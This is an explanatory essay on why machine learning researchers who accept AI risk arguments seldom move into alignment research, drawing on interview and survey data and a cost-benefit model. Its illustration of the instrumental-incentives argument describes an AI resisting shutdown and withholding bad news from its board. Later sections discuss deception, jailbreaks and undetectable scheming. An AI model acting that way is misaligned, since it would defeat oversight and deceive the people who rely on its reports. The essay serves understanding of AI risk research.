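# Why machine learning researchers who find AI risk arguments plausible do not switch to alignment research

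## Accepting a risk argument and changing one's work

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which systems learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. It is the largest topic in artificial intelligence (AI) research. The AI field produced about 258,000 English-language publications in 2024, up from about 102,000 in 2013, according to Stanford HAI's yearly survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*.

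Many machine learning researchers accept that very capable AI systems could be catastrophic, yet few of them change what they work on as a result. Some of them probably don't really believe it. But a researcher can believe it and still have reasons not to switch, some of them good. Telling these cases apart requires looking carefully at what the researcher has accepted and what a change of work would involve.

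### The kinds of research

Capabilities research aims mainly to make AI systems more able, faster or cheaper. Alignment research is technical work meant to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, even when the systems are very capable. It is part of AI safety research, which also covers robustness (keeping a system reliable on unusual or hostile inputs), interpretability (working out what goes on inside a trained network), evaluation and misuse. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, defines AI safety research as research "to identify, prevent, and mitigate unintended behavior in AI systems". This definition fits alignment well but misuse poorly, since a misused system may do exactly what its user intends.

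The meaning of "alignment" varies. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, use it for two largely separate bodies of work, one on safety (deception by AI systems, existential risk) and one on ethics (social bias and other present harms). The question of why researchers don't switch concerns the safety work. Mainstream machine learning here means work in ordinary subfields, such as computer vision or translation, that nobody presents as safety work.

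Alignment research is hard to distinguish from capabilities research, as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) shows. In RLHF, people compare a system's answers, and training pushes the system towards the answers they preferred. The technique began as a safety topic. *A genealogy of AI safety* counts 25 preprints on it in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, and attributes the growth to RLHF becoming standard practice in machine learning. An engineer who tunes a chatbot with RLHF may be doing alignment research, product work or both, and can sincerely describe the job as either.

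### The two arguments

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions, which include loss of control, and systemic risks such as effects on labour markets. Loss of control looks like a real possibility in large part because of two arguments.

According to the alignment-problem argument, highly intelligent systems will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended, and this is dangerous. Designers have to turn what they want into something a computer can optimize, and nobody knows how to do that fully for human values and intentions. If an AI system running a company is told to maximize profit without exploiting people, it will act on the meaning of "exploiting" it learned in training. An error in that meaning matters more when the system is more capable.

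The instrumental-incentives argument is that such systems will have reason to stop people from shutting them off or limiting them, and that this is dangerous. Almost any goal gives a system a reason to stay on, even if nobody builds in a wish to survive, because the system can't reach its goal if it is off. If the company's board must approve each plan and reads only a one-page memo, the system can serve its goal by leaving the bad news out of the memo.

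A researcher who calls these arguments plausible may mean only that the conclusion follows if someone builds systems of this kind, and may still think such systems are two centuries away. The researcher may also mean that the bad outcome has some real probability, say 5%, or that this probability is a reason for them to do something personally. People often consider a risk real without seeing it as a reason to act themselves. For example, most people who expect climate change to do great harm never think of becoming climate scientists.

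Interviews with 97 machine learning researchers in early 2022 suggest that accepting a risk argument is only loosely related to interest in safety work. Among the 50 who answered questions about both, 32% of those who called the alignment-problem argument valid were already working on long-term safety or had some interest in it, compared with 31% of those who did not call it valid. The comparison is weak because the interviewer tended to skip the question about work with people who had rejected the arguments. The 31% therefore comes from about 13 people, who were probably more receptive than most sceptics.

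"Changing one's work" can also mean several things. A researcher can take a new job, for instance on the safety team of an AI company. A professor can keep the job and change the topic, turning a computer vision group into an interpretability group. Both count as switching because safety becomes the main work. A researcher can also switch partially, by adding one safety project to an otherwise unchanged programme. These options differ greatly in how much the researcher gives up. A new job may mean a new employer, city and salary. A new topic doesn't affect salary but makes some of the researcher's expertise less useful, while one added project takes a few months.

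### How large the field is

The newest count covers all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the main general conferences in machine learning, accepted from 2019 to mid-2026. A language model sorted each paper, by title and abstract, into one of four classes: AI safety, reliability and explainability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. Safety papers rose from 9 of 2,701 (0.3%) in 2019 to 999 of 11,979 (8.3%) in 2026, with that year's NeurIPS still to come. The class boundaries are fuzzy, and much safety work never goes to these conferences, so the growth is more trustworthy than the exact share.

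The share is much smaller for alignment research in the narrow sense. Over all years, papers on alignment training (457) and on scalable oversight (164), meaning methods for supervising systems on tasks that people can't easily check, make up about 27% of the safety papers. Interpretability alone accounts for 657 papers. The share is larger under a broader definition of safety. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, which includes work on fairness and explainability, put it at 2% of all AI research for 2017 to 2022, while the conference count gives 0.7% for 2019 to 2022.

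The most recent headcount to list organisations individually, from September 2025, includes about 620 full-time equivalents in technical safety at 68 active organisations, roughly double an estimate of 300 for 2022. The compiler searched for safety organisations, visited their websites and estimated the staff of each. Stanford HAI's figures for AI authors and inventors in 21 countries, excluding China, add up to about 523,000. On those numbers, a little over one in a thousand works full-time in technical safety. The 620 are equivalent to 2.4% of the 26,380 people who attended NeurIPS in 2025.

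The headcount is surely too low. It misses researchers who work on safety in ordinary university departments that don't call themselves safety organisations. It also lists 10 technical staff at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where a member put the number at about 18. Other estimates are rougher. Olson (2026), in the newspaper-style opinion column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, guesses that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Qureshi (2026), in *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems*, written for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gives a figure of a few thousand, but that includes everyone working on the most serious challenges from AI, including policy. Even if the true technical figure were five times the headcount, it would be below 1% of the 523,000.

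These few people did not write most of the safety papers that make up 8% of the total. The conference count includes a search of the 2026 safety papers for links to dedicated safety organisations, training programmes and funders, which found them in 150 of the 954 papers whose text could be retrieved. In 2019, 5 of 9 papers had such links. The search probably missed about a tenth of the affiliations, too few to change the result much. Part of the gap between the two shares also comes from their denominators, since half a million authors and inventors is a far looser group than people with a paper at a top conference.

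So most of these papers come from people outside dedicated safety organisations. Some of them changed topic, some added a project, and some never thought of their work as a move into safety. For example, someone may write a paper on tricking chatbots into breaking their rules out of an interest in computer security, without having any opinion about catastrophe. Moves into dedicated safety jobs are rare, but partial switches may be fairly common, and counting the staff of safety organisations would miss them.

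### A decision model

Suppose a researcher is comparing safety work with their present work. Let *s* be the reduction in risk they expect from their own safety work, and *m* the reduction they expect from carrying on as they are. Let *B* be the weight they give to each unit of risk reduction, and *C* the private cost of switching: what they personally lose in pay, standing, usable expertise or comfort. They move when

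*B*(*s* − *m*) > *C*.

Both *s* and *m* are counterfactual quantities. If an equally good person would fill the researcher's present post next month, *m* is close to zero however useful or harmful the work is. Likewise, *s* is close to zero if the safety team has a queue of equally good applicants. *m* can also be negative, for someone who thinks their present work brings the danger closer. That strengthens the case for leaving, but not necessarily for alignment research, because if *s* is zero, moving to a harmless, unrelated job could do just as much good.

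The meanings of "plausible" differ in which terms they affect. Accepting that an argument is valid does not determine any of them. The probability of the outcome limits *s* and *m*, because nobody can reduce a 5% risk by more than five percentage points. Treating the risk as a reason to act makes *B* greater than zero.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, one unit is a one-in-a-million cut in the probability of catastrophe. Nadia and Tomas would each accept a private loss of $100,000 over a career to achieve one unit, so they have the same *B*. Each expects safety work to achieve 5 units and would lose $300,000 by switching to it. Nadia works on video compression and thinks this has no bearing on the risk, so her *m* is 0. Tomas works on making language models follow instructions and thinks this already cuts the risk by 3 units.

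| | *B* per unit | *s* | *m* | *B*(*s* − *m*) | *C* | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nadia | $100,000 | 5 | 0 | $500,000 | $300,000 | moves |
| Tomas | $100,000 | 5 | 3 | $200,000 | $300,000 | stays |

Tomas takes the risk as seriously as Nadia does and thinks as highly of alignment research, so they would give the same answers to a questionnaire about either.

A partial switch can be worthwhile for him even if a full switch isn't. Suppose he spends a tenth of his time on a safety project, gaining 0.5 units and giving up 0.3. The net gain of 0.2 units is worth $20,000 to him. Since he keeps his employer, his salary and most of his research programme, the private cost might be only $10,000. In that case he should add the project but not change jobs.

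The common reasons for staying put act on different terms:

| Reason for staying | Term | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doubt that alignment research can succeed | *s* | lowers it, perhaps to zero |
| Belief that present work already helps | *m* | raises it |
| Pay and status | *C* | raises it |
| Expertise that does not transfer | *C* and *s* | wastes past investment, and a newcomer achieves less |
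| Dislike of the safety community | *C*, sometimes *s* | makes daily work less pleasant; distrust of the community's judgement also lowers expected results |

Expertise appears under two terms because of what researchers who study scientific careers call the pivot penalty, a measured fall in the impact of people's work as they move further from what they did before. None of the five reasons acts on *B*, so responding to all of them by arguing more forcefully that the risk matters addresses a term that may not have been the obstacle.

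Money changes only *C*. For Tomas as described, halving his private cost to $150,000 is enough to make him move. But if he thought that his present work achieved 6 units against 5 for safety work, *B*(*s* − *m*) would be −$100,000, and a salary rise that brought his private cost down to zero would not move him. A rise that left him $150,000 better off than he is today would make *C* −$150,000, which satisfies the inequality, so he would take the job. He would take it for the money, though, and by his own estimate the world would be slightly more dangerous as a result.

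*C* doesn't appear in *B*(*s* − *m*). If *s* is no larger than *m*, that product is zero or negative for every non-negative *B*, and no salary can turn it into a risk-based reason to move. If *s* is smaller than *m*, a higher *B* makes the person harder to recruit, because the more they care about the risk, the more reason they have to stay.

This framework is an accounting device, not a description of how people decide. Nobody knows their own *s* to within a factor of ten, and many researchers have never compared the two options. They follow a supervisor, a grant or a friend. The terms also affect one another. A researcher with a large salary has a motive to believe that the work behind it is useful, so an argument about *m* may really reflect a private cost. Asking the researcher won't settle this, since the belief may be sincere. Better evidence would come from changing *C* alone, such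 as by offering a safety post at the same pay, and seeing whether the researcher's opinion of their present work also changed.

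## How many researchers agree, and how strongly

The simplest explanation for why so few researchers switch is that their belief in the risk is weak. Someone can grant an argument in conversation, or put the risk at 5% in a survey, without believing it strongly enough to change their work. Most surveys can't settle this because they cover what researchers think about the risk but not what they would do about it. One much smaller study covered both and followed up with the same people some months later.

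### The Gates interviews

*Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (Gates, 2022) discusses interviews with 97 AI researchers. The 32% and 31% compared earlier come from the same interviews. Gates held them in February and early March 2022, for 40 to 60 minutes each, before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Gates's example of recent progress was GPT-3, a language model from 2020.

Gates chose 92 of the interviewees from submissions to NeurIPS and ICML in 2021 and found the other five through recommendations. Sixty-six worked only in academia, 38 were PhD students, and the median age was about 30. Many of them therefore had not yet built up much that they would lose by changing topics.

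Each interview covered the benefits and risks of AI in general. Gates then asked when, if ever, AI systems would be able to replace people in all current jobs, which is loosely called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Next, Gates presented the alignment-problem argument, illustrated by an AI running a company, and the instrumental-incentives argument. The interviewees said what they thought of each. Gates asked some of them whether they would work on alignment research, but the wording varied a good deal. Sometimes Gates asked what would motivate them to do so, and sometimes, supposing they were working on it in a year's time, how that would have come about.

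An assistant tagged common responses in the interview transcripts, with some help and occasional corrections from Gates, who did not check every tag. The assistant did not work blind. Interviewees counted as accepting an argument if they called it valid at any point. By this generous rule, 55 of the 97 accepted the alignment-problem argument and 55 accepted the instrumental-incentives argument. The two groups overlapped only partly, and 44% of the 68 academics who answered both questions accepted both arguments.

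Agreement of this kind can be very weak. Of the 95 interviewees who answered the question, 55 accepted the alignment-problem argument at some point and 58 called it invalid at some point, so at least 18 did both within an hour. The same calculation gives at least 15 people for the instrumental-incentives argument. Of the 55 who accepted the alignment-problem argument, 30 had never heard of AI alignment before.

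Gates found that researchers who accepted both arguments had a higher average h-index, a measure of how often other papers cite someone's work, so inexperience doesn't explain who agreed. They also tended to be at better-ranked universities. That rank correlation was 0.37 among 67 people, and Gates did not correct for the many comparisons she ran.

Fifty people gave a usable answer both on the alignment-problem argument and on whether they would work on alignment:

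| | Called the argument valid | Never called it valid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gave a usable answer about work | 37 of 55 | 13 of 40 |
| Would not work on alignment | 25 (68%) | 9 (69%) |
| Interested, with reservations | 9 (24%) | 4 (31%) |
| Already working on it | 3 (8%) | 0 |

Gates concluded that willingness to work on alignment does not correlate very well with sympathy for the arguments, but added that the correlation would probably have been somewhat stronger if everyone had faced the question. Gates often did not ask sceptics, so as not to frustrate them. If all 27 sceptics without a usable answer would have said no, interest among sceptics would be 10%, against 32% among those who accepted the argument. The true difference might therefore be nothing, or it might be large. The missing answers from sceptics do not affect the finding that 68% of the people who accepted the argument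 and answered the question said no.

Almost all of the 13 interested people (including the four who had never called the argument valid) attached conditions. They wanted to learn more about the problem, or wanted an incentive or a more specific research question, a demand closely related to doubts about whether the field can make progress. Among those who said no, some felt the problem wasn't theirs because they had other priorities, interests, skills or positions. Others wanted to see examples of the danger in current systems first, or thought they were too far from the research frontier to be a good fit.

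Gates suspects that many interviewees took the question more narrowly than intended, as asking whether their research left them enough freedom to add an alignment project close to their existing work. If so, the refusals are stronger evidence about partial switches than about new careers, though someone who would refuse even a partial switch is very unlikely to change jobs.

### What the interviewees did next

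On 29 July 2022, five to six months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees and 82 replied. Forty-two (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had caused them to take new actions in their work. The first result is encouraging for anyone who hopes to recruit through conversation, as the outreach organisation Arkose does. More puzzlingly, the 12 who reported new actions included none of the 13 people who had expressed interest in alignment. Seven of the 12 had said no to working on alignment, and the other five had given no usable answer.

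This result is weak evidence. Eleven of the 13 interested people answered the question about new actions. If each of them had the same 15% chance of acting as everyone else, there would be about a one in six chance that none of them acted. The emailed question also didn't define a new action, which could have meant a new project or a conversation with a colleague. Gates notes that someone could get a colleague involved without changing their own research.

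Accepting an argument did not predict action either. Nine of the 47 people who had called the alignment-problem argument valid reported a new action, compared with 3 of the other 35. For the instrumental-incentives argument the pattern was reversed, with 5 of the 46 who had called it valid reporting a new action, compared with 7 of the other 36. Only 12 people acted, so neither difference is strong evidence. The follow-up is still a reason to distrust expressions of interest, including those that recruiters collect at the end of a good conversation.

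### Larger surveys

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports on the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. It defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the stage at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents assumed that HLMI would exist one day and divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median probability for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5% and the mean was 9%.

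Each respondent also received one of three more direct questions, chosen at random. The broadest asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Another counted only cases caused by human inability to control AI, and the third covered only the next 100 years. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 respondents who answered the broadest question.

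AI Impacts published the fourth round in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, using answers from December 2024. Portfolio's Hungarian article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports 19,874 invitations and 2,052 responses. AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. On the broadest wording of the question, the mean answer was 18.3% and the median was 10%, twice the 2023 median.

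This doubling of the median exaggerates the change in opinion. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so the median is likely to be either 5% or 10%. About 47% of respondents across the three wordings gave at least 10% in 2023, compared with 51% in December 2024. A shift of about four percentage points was enough to double the median. The rise in the mean, from 16.2% to 18.3%, better reflects how much opinion changed.

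Other surveys used different questions. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues surveyed people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. Grace and colleagues report that the 524 participants gave "extremely bad" outcomes a median probability of 2%. In a 2022 survey of 327 computational linguists, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Field surveyed 111 AI experts in 2025, and 78% agreed or strongly agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

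The highest near-term figures come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study, in which experts answer over several rounds and can revise their views. Its 272 experts considered 24 risks and gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years under business as usual. A catastrophe can mean a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, so an expert could expect several and still consider extinction absurd.

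| Answers collected | Respondents | What they judged | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019, Zhang and colleagues | 524 | Share of 100% given to "extremely bad" | Median 2% |
| 2022, computational linguists | 327 | Whether a catastrophe like nuclear war is plausible | 36% agreed |
| 2022, Gates | 97 | Whether each risk argument is valid | 55 said so at some point, for each |
| 2023, Grace and colleagues | 2,704 | Share of 100% given to "extremely bad" | Median 5%, mean 9% |
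| 2023, Grace and colleagues | 1,321 | Probability of extinction or similar, broadest wording | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| December 2024, AI Impacts | Part of the 1,580 | Probability of extinction or similar, broadest wording | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| 2025, Field | 111 | Whether technical researchers should be concerned | 78% agreed |

### Probability questions and open questions

University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers with open questions, so they could describe the risks in their own words. Extinction is far less prominent in their answers than the AI Impacts figures would suggest. The two results are compatible. Suppose a researcher thinks AI is almost certain to spread false information and has a 5% chance of ending humanity. She might mention only false information when asked what worries her about AI, and be counted as worried about extinction only when asked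 for its probability.

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserves over the next 30 years. The spread of false information ranked first, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern, followed by manipulation of public opinion at 79%. The alignment problem, described as a powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because its goals were not set right, ranked seventh, though researchers from the same population gave extinction a median probability of 5%.

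The main objection to asking researchers for a probability is that the question introduces the idea whose popularity it is meant to measure. A respondent who has never thought about extinction still has to answer, and may type 5% because zero looks dogmatic, then forget about it. An AI forecasting review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), warns more generally that rewording such questions can change the answers substantially.

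AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that the result doesn't depend on one wording. Every respondent who completed the survey received two questions about outcomes like extinction, drawn from four wordings. In 2023, the median answer was 5% for three of the wordings and 10% for the fourth.

That is a good reply to the charge that one odd sentence produced the number, but it doesn't show that the answers are precise. The formulation with the higher median must be the one about human inability to control AI, since 51% of its respondents gave at least 10%, against 47% for the broadest wording. Yet losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more probable than all of them together. Different people answered the two questions, so chance may explain much of the gap. Another inconsistency is harder to dismiss. The mean was 16.2% when respondents were asked about extinction,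 but only 9% for an "extremely bad" outcome when they had to divide 100% among five outcomes. Extinction caused by AI is clearly an extremely bad outcome, so the second mean should be at least as high as the first.

Open questions have the opposite weakness. They measure what comes to mind, which depends on the news and on the previous question. A respondent who doesn't mention extinction may think its probability is zero, or 5%, or even 20% if they took the question to be about harms that AI is causing now. If people were asked to name the dangers of driving, most would leave out meteorites because they think a strike is very unlikely, but many would also leave out falling asleep at the wheel because it didn't come to mind.

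Both kinds of survey are subject to selection bias. Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates, which is reassuring about bias by age or country but less so about bias by interest in AI risk. Interest can make a large difference. For example, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at a Harvard event on the subject, asked a close variant of the broadest question before the event began, gave a mean answer of 50.5%. The AI Impacts samples, with a response rate of 10%, could have a milder version of this bias.

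The open-ended question is arguably the better guide to researchers' career choices. People choosing a project or a job are rarely asked for a probability of extinction, so a researcher can sincerely believe the chance is 10% without considering it in the decision. The probability question is more useful for estimating how many people might be open to persuasion if somebody raised the subject.

### The case that agreement is too weak to move anyone

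Even a small probability of catastrophe could justify a career change in principle, since 5% is 50,000 of the one-in-a-million units in the earlier decision model. Whether it does depends on how much of that risk one person can remove. Nadia, the invented researcher in video compression, moved because she expected safety work to remove 5 units, worth $500,000 to her, at a private cost of $300,000. Suppose she had assumed a 10% chance of catastrophe, and that her work would remove a fixed fraction of whatever risk exists. If she thinks the chance is 5%, the same work removes 2.5 units, worth $250,000, and she stays in video compression. Her break-even point is 6%. The difference between the survey medians of 2023 and 2024 would be enough to change her decision, and she might give either number depending on how the question was worded.

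At least 18 interviewees called the alignment-problem argument both valid and invalid within an hour. They may have been thinking it through sensibly, but they had not yet reached a view that anyone should expect them to act on, because people whose views change that easily have good reason not to base a career on them.

Researchers can also think a problem is important without thinking it should be worked on now. Grace and colleagues gave survey respondents a summary of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", which is close to the alignment-problem argument. In 2023, 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. This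 is a reasonable position if high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is several decades off, because better tools may exist by then and work on today's systems may not carry over.

Another view is that the problem is somebody else's responsibility. In 2023, 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports 68% for the 2019 survey, using a broad definition of safety that included robustness and trustworthiness. Supporting more safety research commits respondents to nothing, and they can sincerely want more of it without wanting to do it themselves, just as most people who want more nurses don't intend to become one. The Delphi experts also assigned the most responsibility for dealing with AI risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, which leaves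 out academics such as a professor of computer vision.

Many of Gates's interviewees went further and assumed that companies, governments or society at large already had safety measures in place, or would have them in time. Several common objections to the two arguments are similar, such as that normal development will solve alignment, that testing will catch the errors, or that people will keep oversight. A researcher with this view can accept that the danger would be real if nobody did anything, and still expect their own contribution to be close to nothing because somebody else would have done the work. In the decision model, this lowers *s*, the risk reduction expected from their own safety work. The view is also partly a factual belief, and the small number of full-time technical staff, 620, is some evidence against it.

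Some testimony from inside the companies supports the weak-belief explanation. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a language model) at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". But he also wrote that at Anthropic "the stakes are well-understood" and staff are still "locked in a race". One former employee's impression isn't strong evidence about either company. If he is right about both, weak belief explains much of what happens at OpenAI but little at Anthropic.

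### Testing the explanation against timelines

If the weak-belief explanation is right, and researchers don't act on the risk because it seems far off, then those who expect advanced AI sooner should be more interested in alignment, and interest should grow as people come to expect it sooner.

Gates calls the belief that AGI will happen "approximately a prerequisite" for concern, and the interview data fit this. Of the 73 interviewees who said at some point that AGI would happen, 45 gave a usable answer about whether they were interested in working on alignment, and 16 of those were interested or already working on it. The five who thought AGI would never happen and answered the question all said no. Interviewees were less interested the later they expected AGI, and those who put it more than 200 years away were about as uninterested as those who thought it would never come. The three people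 already working on alignment all expected AGI within 50 years.

When interviewees expected AGI was a better predictor of their interest in alignment research than whether they accepted the alignment-problem argument. But the numbers are small, and causation may run in both directions, since people who work on alignment may have picked up their timelines from colleagues who expect AGI soon.

Since then, researchers have come to expect HLMI much sooner. In the AI Impacts surveys, the year by which respondents give HLMI a 50% chance was 2061 in 2016 and had barely moved by 2022, but it fell to 2047 in 2023 and, Portfolio reports, to 2042 in December 2024. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) argues that AI experts still underestimated the pace of progress in their forecasts for the 18 months to October 2026, so the expected dates have probably moved closer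 since 2024.

The most recent figures come from a survey of 103 researchers that the news outlet Cybernews ran between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% of them think AGI already exists, 24.3% expect it within two years, and 19.4% expect it in three to five years. Together, about two thirds think AGI already exists or will within five years. By contrast, of Gates's 73 interviewees who expected AGI at all, 32% gave it 50 years or less. Cybernews set a lower bar for AGI, the level of a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, while Gates asked about replacing people in every job, but these definitions are unlikely to account for the whole difference. The Cybernews sample is also small, and its respondents needed only to have contributed to a paper or preprint on AI.

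Short timelines are less settled than these dates suggest. AI Impacts also asks when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, which sounds nearly the same as doing every task. The answer in December 2024 was 2098, 56 years later than for HLMI. Grace and colleagues found a similar gap in 2023 and could not explain it. They also found that respondents who named a year for a given probability put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who named a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. A researcher asked to act on a short timeline may therefore reasonably doubt their own forecast. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on interviews with 25 leading researchers from companies and universities, describes researchers as divided over whether and when AI systems could begin to improve themselves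 at a runaway pace.

The number of technical safety staff roughly doubled between 2022 and September 2025, and the share of safety papers at the main conferences also rose. This fits the prediction that interest in alignment would grow as the dates came closer, but new jobs and funding could have produced the same growth without changing anyone's beliefs. The field is also still tiny. If distant timelines had been the main thing holding researchers back, an 18-year fall in the median date should probably have moved more of them. Distance looks like a real barrier, but others seem to have remained as timelines shortened.

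Shorter timelines may instead have changed what researchers want others to do. In 2023, 35% of respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey said that slower AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, while 39% preferred faster progress. In the Cybernews survey, nearly four in ten wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to describe the same survey, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping. Beyond some point, shorter timelines could make switching less attractive, because someone who expects AGI in three years may well conclude that a new research career would start too late to help and that regulation is the better hope.

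### Strong believers

The best test of the weak-belief explanation would be people who believe strongly in the risk and do other work anyway. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites high estimates of the chance of extinction from two well-known researchers. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, puts it above 10% within the next decade, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts it at about 50% without a date. But Hubinger already works on alignment, as the weak-belief explanation would predict for someone whose belief is strong.

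The same problem affects the non-profit Palisade Research's 2026 video interviews with current and former staff of the leading AI companies. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade recruited interviewees through its own contacts, and that it admits safety team members are over-represented. One of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more and says he would leave if he didn't think his work directly reduced the risk.

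Nobody has surveyed the comparison group, researchers in the same companies who put the risk at 10% or more and work on making the models more capable. The AI Impacts surveys probably include too few of them. Portfolio notes that AI Impacts finds its respondents through papers at academic venues, where the leading companies publish less and less.

No published survey seems to have recorded both how likely a large group of researchers think a catastrophe is and whether they would change their work, and then checked years later who did. Gates came closest, with 82 replies after less than six months. Without such a survey, we can't tell whether a researcher whose estimate rises from 5% to 20% becomes more likely to switch. Existing surveys also omit what researchers would give up for a given cut in the risk, and how much they think one more person in alignment research would achieve. A researcher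 who puts the risk at 30% but thinks one more person would achieve nothing has good reason not to switch, yet would appear likely to switch in every existing survey.

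## Doubt that alignment research can make progress

Researchers can have different reasons for thinking that one more person in alignment would achieve nothing. Some find the problem too vague to work on. Some think it is too early to start, because the dangerous systems don't exist yet, and some think the problem is too hard for anyone. Others believe that progress is possible but that they are poorly suited to making it. Each doubt lowers *s*, the risk reduction researchers expect from their own safety work, but evidence that removes one doubt may not affect the others.

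### Too vague to work on

A machine learning researcher usually wants a problem with a definition, a way to measure success, a baseline to beat and results within months. Machine translation has all four. The task is to translate a German sentence into English, the measure is how closely the output matches human translations, and the baseline is last year's best system. An experiment takes days or weeks, so a PhD student soon finds out whether an idea works.

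Much early alignment research offered little of this. David Duvenaud, a professor at the University of Toronto, estimated in February 2022 that he had spent 400 or 500 hours on safety research. In Gates's *Interview with David Duvenaud*, he said that he and his collaborators usually identified a problem and then realised that they could only "articulate this issue, and then demonstrate it in a toy world". For example, a system that learns what people want from what they do might watch a distracted driver crash and conclude that the driver wanted to crash. Showing this in a simulation is enough for a paper, but Duvenaud found such papers unsatisfying because the point seemed obvious once he had thought about it.

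Duvenaud also said of questions like AI safety, "You can only really demonstrate their worth by argument", and added that people should generally not trust themselves to evaluate arguments. Although he was sympathetic to the field, he described the sceptics' doubt well. If only argument separates good work from bad, a researcher could spend ten years on a wrong idea without finding out.

A small pilot study of introductions to AI safety found a similar preference for concrete problems. The organisers picked authors at random from the 2021 NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR conferences. About 28 of them went through the same eight texts and talks in a set order and rated each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. Jacob Steinhardt's *More is Different for AI* ranked first. Gates's talk about the interviews and an essay by Samuel Bowman addressed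 to language researchers roughly tied for second, ahead of pieces by John Schulman and Stuart Russell. Paul Christiano's overview of alignment work came sixth, Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard seventh, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's talk on existential risk last.

The organisers concluded that researchers preferred technical texts written for a machine learning audience, usually by machine learning researchers. This fits the participants' comments, which asked for empirical evidence and criticised philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fear. But authorship can't be the whole explanation, since Christiano is a machine learning researcher and his text ranked sixth. The two lowest-ranked texts were also the most direct about existential risk, so participants may have been reacting to the conclusion. Participants who liked a text also wouldn't necessarily choose to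 work on its subject.

Whether alignment is too vague depends on the question. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) points out that many failures of current models already have public benchmarks, such as MASK for deception and HarmBench for jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules). In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, four researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) address the much less tractable question of how to tell whether the next, more capable model is scheming, by which they mean covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.

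| What a researcher wants | Deception in a current model | Scheming in a more capable successor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Definition | Under pressure, the model states something it privately knows to be false | The model covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective |
| Measure | Public benchmarks | Only indirect signs, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models |
| Baseline | The same model's score before the fix | None, because nobody has built the model yet |
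| Feedback | About 30 minutes of training, then a test | The decisive result comes after deployment, when it may be too late |

The items in the right-hand column matter more for catastrophic risk, and doubt about progress on them is largely correct. Bowkis and colleagues explain that capabilities researchers train a model, score it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. Nobody can do this with scheming, because it would mean giving a powerful model a real chance to cause serious harm and watching what it does. Researchers instead measure proxies and have to judge how much they can infer about scheming from the results.

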